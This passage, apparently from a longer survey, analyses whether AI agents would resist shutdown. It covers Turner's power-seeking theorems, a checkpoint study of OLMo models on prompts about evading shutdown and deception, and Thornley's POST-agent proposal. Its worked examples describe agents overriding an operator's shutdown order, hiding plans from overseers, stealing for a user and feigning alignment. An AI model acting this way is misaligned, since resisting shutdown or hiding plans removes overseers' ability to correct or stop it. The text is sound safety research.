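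This agent is retargetable, because it stops 80% of the time when S has the highest reward and continues 80% of the time when we swap the rewards of S and A. The theorem still gives a ratio of three to one, because it counts the reward assignments that make continuing more likely than stopping. The agent's overall chance of continuing is a separate quantity, which falls as the agent makes more mistakes and reaches one half when it errs half the time.

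An agent that picks at random among acceptable final outcomes, rather than insisting on the best, can be just as likely to continue as an optimal agent. Suppose the rewards are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the agent accepts any state worth at least 3. S is acceptable in half of the assignments, and the agent then chooses between S and one other state with equal chance. In the other half it always continues. Its overall probability of continuing is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/4, the same as the optimal agent's.

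If the agent lowers its standard and accepts any state worth at least 1, it picks one of the four states at random and still continues three quarters of the time. Under either standard, no assignment of values makes it more likely to stop than to continue, so it meets the definition of retargetability without a reshuffle.

This agent picks a random *outcome* and then acts to reach it, whereas an agent that picked its first action at random would continue only half the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first agent to someone driving to a randomly chosen destination, and the second to someone turning the steering wheel at random.

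Suppose an agent considers stopping (S) first and accepts it whenever it is worth at least 0.2. If the four rewards are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1, S is worth at least 0.2 in 80% of cases, so the agent stops at least that often. If it chooses the best state whenever S falls short, it also stops when S is worth less than 0.2 but is still the best of the four, which adds only 0.04 percentage points.

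This agent isn't retargetable from stopping to continuing, because with rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 it stops in all 24 assignments. With rewards of 0.9, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, however, it stops only in the six assignments where S gets 0.9. A procedure that isn't retargetable can therefore still avoid shutdown in many cases, and this agent is reassuring only if shutdown usually meets its standard.

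| Agent | Chance of continuing | Retargetable from stopping to continuing? |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best outcome | 75% | Yes |
| Errs 20% of the time | 65% | Yes |
| Picks at random among acceptable outcomes | 75% | Yes |
| Accepts S if it is worth at least 0.2 | Just under 20% | No |

The last agent is different because it treats S as a default, and reshuffling the rewards doesn't change the default. If the default were also part of the parameter, and could just as easily have been A, B or C, most settings would again favor continuing. We therefore need to know whether designers can reliably make shutdown the default. They would also have to preserve it during training. The agent sometimes accepts a reward of 0.3 when 0.9 is available, so training that rewards better outcomes could remove the default.

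### Montezuma's Revenge

A learning agent also has to discover its options before it can choose among them. Turner and Tadepalli study this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game was hard for learning algorithms for many years because it rarely gives any reward.

Here the procedure is the whole training process, which takes in a reward function and produces a policy. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether the screen after 1,000 steps is one that the player can see only by leaving the first room. A planner that could search every sequence of moves for the most rewarding final screen would usually leave, because far more screens are possible outside the room than inside it. The n in Theorem 3.6 is the number of possible screens outside the room divided by the number inside, rounded down.

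Real learning algorithms can't search that thoroughly. For these, Turner and Tadepalli consider a reward that adds a fixed amount for each item the player holds at the end, and they reshuffle the values of the items. The results depend on how well the algorithm explores:

- DQN, an algorithm published in 2015, isn't good enough at exploring to leave the first room. Rewards outside the room never affect what it learns, so no reshuffle of the item values can make it leave.
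- An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can find a sword as well as the key in the first room. If it stays because the key is worth more, exchanging the two values sends it out for the sword.
- Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed for games with few rewards, can probably find many more combinations of items, so it should be more retargetable still.

The argument about the sword understates the tendency to leave because, according to Turner and Tadepalli, this algorithm can also finish with both items. If both have positive value, they are worth more together than the key alone, so an algorithm that reliably found the best combination would leave at every setting.

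Suppose the agent in the running example has the same limitation. It has to solve a puzzle during training to discover how to reach H, and it ends up in S if it fails. If it succeeds with probability p and then chooses optimally, it continues with probability 0.75p. This is 7.5% for an agent that succeeds one time in ten and nearly 75% for one that almost always succeeds. A system may therefore show no sign of avoiding shutdown because it hasn't discovered how.

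Turner and Tadepalli made this point about real systems in 2022, when they said that agents of the time were not dangerous because they could not learn such complex behavior. They speculated that better training methods would tend to be more retargetable, since a useful method has to work for many tasks. This is plausible, but the analysis of the game is partly informal, and it doesn't show how quickly the tendency grows in other environments.

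To support a prediction of survival, retargetability must also concern outcomes that the agent has to survive to reach. Suppose that climbing down the ladder is the only one of the five opening moves that doesn't kill the player. If changing a parameter redirects a procedure among these moves, the procedure will usually choose one of the four deadly ones, because there are more of them. But a procedure that we can retarget among later outcomes will usually climb down, because almost everything else in the game requires staying alive.

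### Goals compatible with training

These results still count the settings of a training process, but developers train a system on a particular set of rewards and then use it in new situations. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) examine that case in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the training-compatible goal set as the goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of them. They then prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that an agent facing a choice about shutdown in a new situation is likely to avoid shutdown.

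In the running example, training might not determine whether the agent continues. If training never involved S, A, B or C, it is compatible with every way of assigning rewards to those four states. If all 24 ways of ordering the states by reward are equally likely, the agent continues in 18 of them.

Now suppose training did include S and taught the agent to value it at 3, while its values for A, B and C are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 4. The chance that all three are below 3 is (3/4)³, or about 42%, so the agent continues about 58% of the time. If training had taught it to value S at 4, it would never strictly prefer to continue. The result therefore depends on what training has taught the agent about shutdown.

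This approach is more realistic than counting all possible goals, because it uses the training data to rule some out. But the earlier objections to drawing goals at random still apply to the goals that remain, because two goals can fit the training rewards equally well even when one is much easier for a neural network to learn.

Turner has gone further and no longer uses optimal policies as a guide to trained agents. In an early forum discussion of his theorems, another researcher argued that thinking about optimal policies was misguided, because finding one in a realistic environment would take infinite computation and the result would be more like a complete cheat sheet than a skill. The researcher added that a randomly initialized network trained on a random reward function would probably get stuck early and never develop anything we could call a goal.

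Turner replied at the time that it made sense to understand the ideal case first, and that a very capable agent wouldn't have to be optimal to notice that most goals are easier to achieve without being shut down. He later added a note that the critic had been right and that ignoring the point had made his work much less useful. He still thinks we may learn something from the theorems about agents that plan with an internal utility function, but not about policies that are optimal for a training reward.

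The theorems therefore have a narrower use. If we have evidence that a trained system represents outcomes internally and chooses among them by their value, we can ask whether its choices are retargetable. Knowing only the reward function its developers used isn't enough.

### Which behaviors training makes more common

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning (RL). The framework predicts that if developers vary the training tasks more without using more computation, strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward, will gain an advantage.

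The forum post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a mathematical toy model. In the model, reasoning about reward can come to dominate even if it is rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be. This is a reason to look for reward-seeking in broadly trained systems, although a system can seek reward without trying to gain control over anything else.

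A trait can also spread without being useful in itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a simple simulation in which the reward depends only on an action's quality, but some actions also have an irrelevant trait. The trait becomes more common if it usually accompanies high quality and less common if it usually accompanies low quality. If no available action has the trait, training can't make it appear.

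*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how RL will change a language model's behavior, based on how common the behavior is before RL and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. The developers compared predicted and actual changes across 318 training runs and found that using both factors was more accurate than using only the model's behavior before RL.

We can see how this works by training a policy in the running example with the original rewards of 4 for A, 3 for S, 2 for B and 1 for C. Suppose the untrained policy stops half the time, goes to B or C 24% of the time each, and goes to A only 2% of the time. In each round of training, every extra point of reward doubles how common a choice becomes relative to the others:

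| Rounds of training | Chance of continuing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 28% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 98% |

At first, continuing usually leads to B or C, which are worse than S, so training makes continuing less common. Going to A remains rare for a few rounds, but it earns the most and eventually dominates. If the untrained policy never went to A, the chance of continuing would fall towards zero and stay there, as with the algorithm that never leaves the first room. The optimal policy is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to predict which of these will happen or what a partly trained agent will do.

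These methods let us estimate the pressure towards power-seeking in a particular training process. We would measure how often a system already takes steps to gain power before RL, and whether the episodes in which it does so earn more reward.

### A study of 16 checkpoints

Training doesn't always increase the signs of power-seeking. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested and compared 16 checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model.

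The earliest checkpoint was trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and the next was also trained on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO). The other 14 came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems.

Each checkpoint responded to the same 76 prompts from the InstrumentalEval benchmark. The prompts cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behavior, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and responses scoring at least 0.5 counted as showing the behavior. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same responses as a check.

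| Checkpoint | Responses showing the behavior | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| DPO | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| RLVR, step 600 | 31.6% | 69.7% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| RLVR, step 1,050 | 18.4% | 80.3% |
| RLVR, final | 11.8% | 88.2% |

The rate almost doubled by step 200 of RLVR and then fell to less than half its starting level. Most of the early rise came before RLVR began. Between SFT and the final checkpoint, 13 prompts stopped producing the behavior and three started to. The abstract and main text give different p-values for this decline, all between 0.009 and 0.03, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

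The peak is less certain. At step 200 the judges disagreed about 34 of the 76 responses, almost as many as the 35 that GPT-4o counted as showing the behavior. The 95% confidence interval for the peak, 34% to 58%, also overlaps with the intervals for several nearby checkpoints.

Alparslan and colleagues checked whether the wording of the prompts could explain the decline. Differences in framing, such as whether a prompt sounded harmful, explained only about 15% of the variation in scores. The decline also stayed the same after they used a statistical method to remove the pattern that distinguished harmful from neutral prompts. But the average scores at all 16 checkpoints were unchanged to three decimal places, so this step may not have been able to reveal much about the averages.

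The researchers' 1,024-token limit on responses might matter too, because a checkpoint that reasons longer could reach the limit before describing a plan.

A larger model from the same family, OLMo-3-32B-Think, showed a similar decline, from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% at the end of RLVR. The researchers tested only those two checkpoints, so we don't know whether its rate also rose in between.

They suggest that RLVR on mathematics and coding gives a model little reason to gather resources or deceive people, because neither helps it produce a correct answer. This fits with the research on how traits spread, but the study didn't compare different kinds of reward. It also doesn't test Theorem 3.6, because training on one set of rewards shows only one member of an orbit. A test of the theorem would have to train the same model on many reshuffled versions of those rewards.

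Another test of the same model family gave a similarly reassuring result. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The experiment uses invented documents to teach checkpoints that their grader wants one thing and another authority, such as their users, wants something else, then measures which one each checkpoint tries to please. In the original experiment, later checkpoints of an OpenAI model sided more with the grader, but vigji didn't find this effect in Olmo 3. The effect may therefore depend on the model and its training.

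### What written answers can show

A high score on InstrumentalEval shows that a model reasons about evading shutdown or deceiving people when given certain prompts. Some of the prompts come close to asking for this reasoning. One tells the model that it is organizing a climate conference that skeptics may disrupt, and asks for its plans, including steps that people might not notice immediately. A model could describe such steps because the prompt suggests them, yet not take them when it has real tools.

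*Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* raises the possibility that language models sometimes also scheme because they are imitating the many stories people have written about AI systems that do. Byrnes thinks a more direct explanation is that developers train models to remain helpful and honest in the future, and a model that cares about its future behavior has a reason to resist changes to it. The same written answer fits both explanations, but they suggest different ways to prevent scheming.

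Low scores are ambiguous too. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a model might have stopped reasoning deceptively, or it might only have become less likely to write such reasoning down. This is a particular problem for prompts about strategically appearing aligned, since a model that succeeded at appearing aligned would get a low score.

Changing what a model stands to gain can help show why it resists shutdown. In the running example, suppose one agent continues because it has the original utilities, and another continues because it is copying stories about robots that refuse to stop. Both might write that they would rather not shut down. If command a becomes unreliable, the first agent will stop once its risk of landing in C exceeds one in three, but the imitator has no reason to change its answer at that point.

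A test like this needs to give the model real choices whose consequences it can predict, and it should include cases where the model can avoid shutdown only by giving up something it otherwise tries to get. Even then, the results apply only to the situations tested and the abilities the model had at the time. A weak model might accept shutdown because it doesn't know how to avoid it, so developers would need to repeat the test as the model becomes more capable.

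## Deciding whether the two arguments support each other

Without tests of that kind, people who expect an AI system to resist shutdown often run the two arguments together, since each seems to supply what the other lacks. The coherence argument has no way of counting goals, while the optimal-policy theorems count goals but take it for granted that the agent optimizes. Joined together, they give this chain:

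1. An advanced AI system will avoid needless losses, so it will act as if it maximizes expected utility.
2. Its utilities will belong to final outcomes, and it will look far enough ahead to care about them.
3. For most ways of assigning utilities to final outcomes, the best policy avoids shutdown.
4. So the system will avoid shutdown, unless its utility function is one of the exceptions.

The coherence argument is supposed to establish step 1, and the theorems establish step 3 for suitable environments. Neither argument supports step 2, which people usually leave out. Step 1 often goes undefended too. Thorstad notes that many arguments that AI systems will pursue power because it is useful rest on the undefended assumption that these systems optimize goals.

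### From preferences to utility functions

The theorems count reward functions, while the coherence argument concerns preferences, so the chain works only if the count carries over from one to the other. Turner proved that it does. In the running example, his proof goes like this:

1. Start with a coherent agent whose preferences over lotteries match the original utilities, 4 for A, 3 for S, 2 for B and 1 for C.
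2. Exchange S and A in its preferences. The new agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the old agent would prefer it after we exchanged S and A in both lotteries.
3. Work out the new agent's utility function. Exchanging two outcomes in a lottery changes its expected utility in the same way as exchanging their utilities, so the new agent has 4 for S and 3 for A. As a check, the old agent prefers a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C (worth 3.1) to S for certain (worth 3). The new agent prefers a 70% chance of S and a 30% chance of C to A for certain, and its utilities give 3.1 and 3 again.
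4. Pair every reshuffled set of preferences with a reshuffled utility function in this way. An agent's choices stay the same if we double all its utilities or add 10 to each, so it doesn't matter which version we pick.
5. Carry over the count. Continuing is best for 18 of the 24 utility functions, so it is also best for 18 of the 24 sets of preferences.

A reader found a mistake in how the original proof applied the reshuffling, and Turner corrected it. The mistake didn't affect the conclusion, which requires only some one-to-one pairing between preferences and utility functions.

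The result translates between two descriptions of the same agents, so we can replace "most utility functions" in the theorems with "most coherent preferences". It gives no new reason to expect an AI system to be coherent. The translation also requires all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because no single utility function can represent preferences that don't rank every pair of options.

### Coherence as evidence

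Turner concludes that, where the theorems apply, learning that an agent is coherent is evidence that it prefers to stay alive and keep its options open. Suppose we expect an incoherent agent to choose between stopping and continuing by tossing a coin. A coherent, far-sighted agent with utilities over final states continues with probability 3/4 if all 24 rankings of those states are equally likely. If we thought an agent was incoherent and then learn that it is coherent in this way, our estimate of its chance of continuing rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If we had thought it equally likely to be coherent or incoherent, our estimate rises from 5/8 to 3/4.

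If we start with even odds that the agent is coherent, seeing it continue raises that probability to 60%, and seeing it stop lowers it to one third. An agent that stops because it ranks S first would look less coherent by this test, although nothing is wrong with its preferences.

The increase from 1/2 to 3/4 depends on comparing the agent with one that tosses a coin, but incoherent agents can behave in other ways. One might pick a final state at random and then go there. Another might have a definite preference between every two states, but with a cycle in its preferences. Of the 64 ways to set the six pairwise preferences among S, A, B and C, 24 are consistent rankings and 40 contain a cycle. If the agent stops only when it prefers S to each of the other three, it continues in 38 of those 40 cases.

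| Incoherent agent used for comparison | Its chance of continuing | Effect of learning that the agent is coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin between stopping and continuing | 50% | Rises to 75% |
| Picks a final state at random | 75% | No change |
| Has circular preferences, all equally likely | 95% | Falls to 75% |

Coherence lowers the estimate in the last row because it rules out circular preferences, which make it hard for any one state, including S, to beat all the others. To treat coherence as evidence about a real system, we therefore need some idea of how the system would behave if it were not coherent.

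The figure of 3/4 also depends on what the agent assigns utilities to. If it assigns them to action histories, and it can still issue commands after being stopped, the histories split evenly between the options. As Turner points out, learning that the agent is coherent then gives us no evidence about which option it will choose.

In a comment on Turner's post, the researcher Abram Demski thought this contrast might finally give "goal-directed" a precise meaning. Preferences would count as goal-directed if they belong to a class in which most members favor survival and similar means, but not if most members of their class produce random-looking behavior. This is useful for sorting classes of preferences but doesn't sort individual agents very well. For example, an agent that ranks S first belongs to the goal-directed class, yet it shuts itself down at the first opportunity.

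### The missing premise

In a forum discussion, Turner and Shah disagreed about whether coherence alone is enough to predict power-seeking. Shah held that we have to add an assumption, such as the existence of a resource that the agent doesn't value for its own sake. Turner replied that coherence is sometimes enough, depending on what the agent is coherent over. He said this wasn't an added assumption, because any coherence argument already specifies what the agent is coherent over.

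Shah thought they were mostly arguing about the word "assumption". He asked Turner to consider the claim that a superintelligent AI will satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and will therefore pursue convergent instrumental goals. He expected them to agree that this is invalid, or at least incomplete, and wrote out a fuller version:

```
?  →  coherent over outcomes that are states of the world
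coherent over outcomes that are states of the world  →  convergent instrumental goals
```

Turner's work supports the lower line. Shah wanted to know what replaces the question mark, because he was looking for reasons to think people might actually build an agent that causes a catastrophe. He didn't find the required assumption obvious.

Turner is right about the mathematics, because a theorem about agents with utilities over final states needs no further premise. But anyone who uses the chain to predict an AI system's behavior needs both lines, so Shah's objection still applies. Evidence about how developers trained the system might fill in the question mark, but money pumps can't, because they already assume what the agent cares about.

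Turner suspected that resources would link the two arguments better, and quoted two suggestions by Wentworth. In a real-time strategy game, players constantly create and destroy units and buildings, but over long periods only a few resource counts matter. Players who want to control anything far in the future therefore compete for the same few resources, whatever they want to use them for. This is a fact about the game, so we can study it without assuming anything about the players' preferences.

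Wentworth also suggested using this fact to define resources. Suppose the agent faces the running example in two distant places, and its actions in one affect the other only through the number of coins it has left. The coins are then its resource, and wasting none of them in one place leaves it as much freedom as possible in the other. If this worked in general, the same feature of the environment would explain why many goals favor collecting coins and why we can use coins to test for coherence. However, the suggestion is only a sketch, and it applies only to agents that care about what happens in both places.

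### Whether the theorems need coherence

One can accept the counting results and doubt the coherence argument, as Tarsney does. He assumes that agents maximize expected utility, and calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption". He uses it as an account of instrumental rationality, which leaves an agent's final goals open. One could try to justify the assumption by arguing that optimization eliminates agents that are open to sure losses, but he is skeptical of that argument and cites the criticisms by Thornley and Bales.

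He expects AI agents for a different reason. He doesn't find it obvious that every sufficiently capable system must be an agent, but he thinks people will probably choose to build increasingly agentic ones because a system that can carry out complex plans can replace human labor. This economic forecast is plausible and doesn't depend on money pumps. But it supports something weaker than exact maximization, since a system can carry out plans well and still have gaps in its preferences.

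Tarsney's results apply to agents that value each position by the best lottery available from it, regardless of what they gave up to get there. An agent that protects itself from money pumps by refusing anything worse than an option it passed up doesn't choose this way, so those results don't cover it, even though no trader can exploit it.

Other counting results make weaker assumptions. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers agents that choose badly, as long as they are retargetable, meaning that reshuffling their goals redirects their choices. Krakovna and Kramar also state their shutdown theorem in terms of retargetability. Counting works even for circular preferences. Suppose an agent prefers S to everything else but has circular preferences among A, B and C, so it stops. If we exchange S and A in its preferences, it prefers A to everything else, so it continues. Reshuffling these preferences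 gives eight different arrangements, and six of them favor continuing. This is the same three quarters as for coherent agents, so a count can favor survival without coherence.

### An agent designed to break the chain

We can test the chain on agents meant to pursue goals competently without resisting shutdown. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is one possible "life" of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST-agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behavior, so an agent without a preference between two options chooses between them at random.

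If S in the running example is a short life, and A, B and C are longer lives of equal length, then a POST-agent with the original ranking always chooses A over B but chooses at random between S and A. That seems to give it an even chance of resisting shutdown.

Thornley replies that a competent agent never faces such a clear-cut choice, because it can't be certain that either shutdown or resistance will succeed. Each option therefore leaves some chance of every trajectory length. An agent that gave some length a probability of zero could never raise that probability by ordinary updating, whatever evidence it saw, and would accept terrible bets against that length. The important question in practice is whether the agent will give something up to change these probabilities.

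Suppose the operator has ordered a shutdown that works 90% of the time if the agent complies. Overriding the order cuts the chance of shutdown to 10% but reduces the agent's utility by half a unit. If the agent isn't shut down, it reaches A.

| Option | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 90% | 3 | 4 |
| Override | 10% | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The expected utility of complying is 3.1 and that of overriding is 3.4, so a maximizer overrides. But complying is better whether or not the agent ends up being shut down. Overriding has the higher expected utility only because it makes the long life more likely, and a POST-agent doesn't prefer the long life.

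Thornley argues that a competent agent with no preference among several things won't give up anything to make one of them more likely. In his example, a customer with no favorite ice cream flavor won't bribe the shop's staff to bias the wheel that picks the flavor. He proves that this condition, together with an extension of POST to lotteries, implies **Neutrality**, meaning that the agent never gives up anything to shift probability between trajectory lengths. More precisely, if two options leave the same lengths possible, and one option is better at some length and at least as good at every other, the agent chooses that one.

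Neutrality gives no answer when one option is better in a short life and the other is better in a long one. A stronger result, **Neutrality+**, covers those cases. It applies to two options, X and Y, that leave the same finite set of lengths possible:

```
choose X over Y if   u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + ...  >  u₁(Y₁) + u₂(Y₂) + ...
```

Here X₁ is what option X offers if the agent's life has the first possible length, u₁ is the agent's expected utility for lives of that length, and so on. The formula leaves out how likely each length is. A Neutrality+ agent therefore acts like a maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down, even if it knows that it can. In the example, complying scores 3 + 4 = 7 and overriding scores 2.5 + 3.5 = 6, so it complies. It would still comply if A were worth 1,000.

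The sum makes sense only if the utilities for short and long lives are on the same scale. Thornley sets the scale using two lotteries, each giving an even chance of a short or a long life. One lottery adds a coin to the short life, and the other adds one to the long life. If developers train the agent to be indifferent between the lotteries, a coin counts equally in either life.

The proof works by trading utility between lengths. Suppose X offers a utility of 5 in a short life and 1 in a long one, while Y offers 2 and 3. X has the higher total, but neither option is better at both lengths. Neutrality requires the agent to choose X over a slightly worse option that offers 4.8 and 0.9. Given the shared scale, the agent is indifferent between that worse option and one that moves 2.5 units from the short life to the long one, which gives 2.3 and 3.4. This last option is better than Y at both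 lengths, so the agent prefers X to Y, assuming its preferences are transitive and meet a weak form of independence.

Neutrality+ also lets the agent invest. Thornley compares making $1 now with making $3 later. The first option scores 1 in a short life and 1 in a long one, for a total of 2. The second scores 0 in a short life and 3 in a long one, for a total of 3, so the agent chooses the second.

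### What the arguments predict about POST-agents

The coherence argument doesn't predict that a POST-agent will resist shutdown, because an agent can have incomplete preferences without being exploitable. No single utility function represents a POST-agent's preferences across both short and long trajectories, so we can't infer that it would give up anything to run for longer.

The argument still has some force. Thornley points out that a Neutrality+ agent's preferences are complete over the choices it will actually face, since all of them leave the same lengths of life possible. But these preferences violate the independence axiom. The agent may prefer X to Y and yet prefer an even chance of Y or Z to an even chance of X or Z, because adding Z changes what it can expect from a long life. Thornley accepts that money pumps for independence might push such an agent to change its preferences.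 He expects changing them to be difficult and to use up resources, and he thinks the agent would choose the method that uses the fewest, which people would probably notice.

The optimal-policy theorems don't predict resistance either, because their method of swapping utilities between outcomes no longer works. If we assign the utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 to S, A, B and C in each of the 24 possible orders, a maximizer overrides the operator's instruction in 18 cases, while a Neutrality+ agent never does. Swapping the utilities changes which long life the agent wants, but it never gives the agent a reason to give something up for a long life instead of a short one. The theorems remain true, but they apply to agents that maximize one total across lives of every length.

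Both arguments still apply to other kinds of power. Among lives of the same length, a POST-agent can be an ordinary maximizer. If the operator's coin would let the agent reach a better state, it has the same reason to take the coin as any other agent. It will also give something up to avoid damage that isn't shutdown. Thornley's example is a trash-collecting robot that waits for traffic to clear, because being hit by a car would leave it useless without shortening its life. So even if the proposal works, it removes a reason to resist shutdown but not the reasons to gather resources.

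### Objections to the proposal

An agent that ignores its effect on shutdown can be reckless. Thornley describes a choice between working and stealing for a user. Working earns $1 with a 1% chance of early shutdown, and stealing earns $2 with a 99% chance. If the agent avoids early shutdown, it makes another $100. Working yields $100 on average and stealing yields $3, but the agent steals because stealing earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft. This is a good reply when the damage is a small theft, but it is much less reassuring if the agent could do something irreversible before anyone stopped it.

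In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) compares POST-agents to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they go to jail for it. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley answers a similar comparison by noting that such reasoning is a mistake only for someone who prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. A POST-agent has no corresponding preference between long and short lives.

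That answers the charge of irrationality, but users may still suffer a loss, which Thorstad calls a safety tax. In his example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. The agent can collect one coin in the short game and 100 in the long one. An agent trained to vary its trajectory length presses the button only half the time, so it averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100.

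Agents might also **take survival as evidence** of their own power. Suppose resisting shutdown and surviving would show the agent that it is powerful enough to get 5 from a long life, instead of 3.5. Overriding then scores 2.5 + 5 = 7.5, and the agent no longer complies. Thornley expects such cases to be rare in practice. Surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would prefer feeble attempts. In his example, such an attempt lowers the chance of shutdown only from 90% to 89.99%.

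A related problem is **managing the news**. Suppose an agent is about to see the result of a coin toss. After a bad result, it will have a long life and make $2. After a good result, it will probably be shut down early with $2, but it would make $5 if it survived. Before seeing the result, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown only if the result is good. Short lives are worth $2 with or without the robot, but the robot raises the average value of a long life from $2.50 to $3.33, because more of the long lives follow a good result. A Neutrality+ agent builds the robot if it is free but not if it costs $1, so Thornley suggests making such commitments expensive.

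One reader raised a problem that is harder to quantify. People can obstruct an agent without shutting it down, for example by disconnecting command a, and a POST-agent has a reason to prevent that, perhaps by hiding its plans. Thornley thought people who noticed bad behavior would probably just shut the system down. The proposal is therefore safer when operators respond to trouble by shutting the agent down than when they block one action at a time and leave it running.

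Whether training can produce POST-agents is partly an empirical question. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train reinforcement-learning agents and language models with a reward function that penalizes them for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. Thorstad reports that agents trained this way in small grid worlds chose almost evenly between lengths while collecting nearly as many coins as possible at each length. These results are encouraging, but they concern only random choice between known lengths. Thornley derives from his conditions on competent agents that, under uncertainty, an agent would also not give up anything to survive, and this behavior needs to be tested separately.

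Thorstad also doubts that the tax is worthwhile, because an ordinary maximizer might not resist shutdown in the first place. If the agent with the original utilities takes an operator's order to stop as a warning that continuing could lead to C instead of A, it will stop once it puts the probability of C above one in three. This works only if the agent trusts the warning and also ranks the outcome that worries the operator below shutdown.
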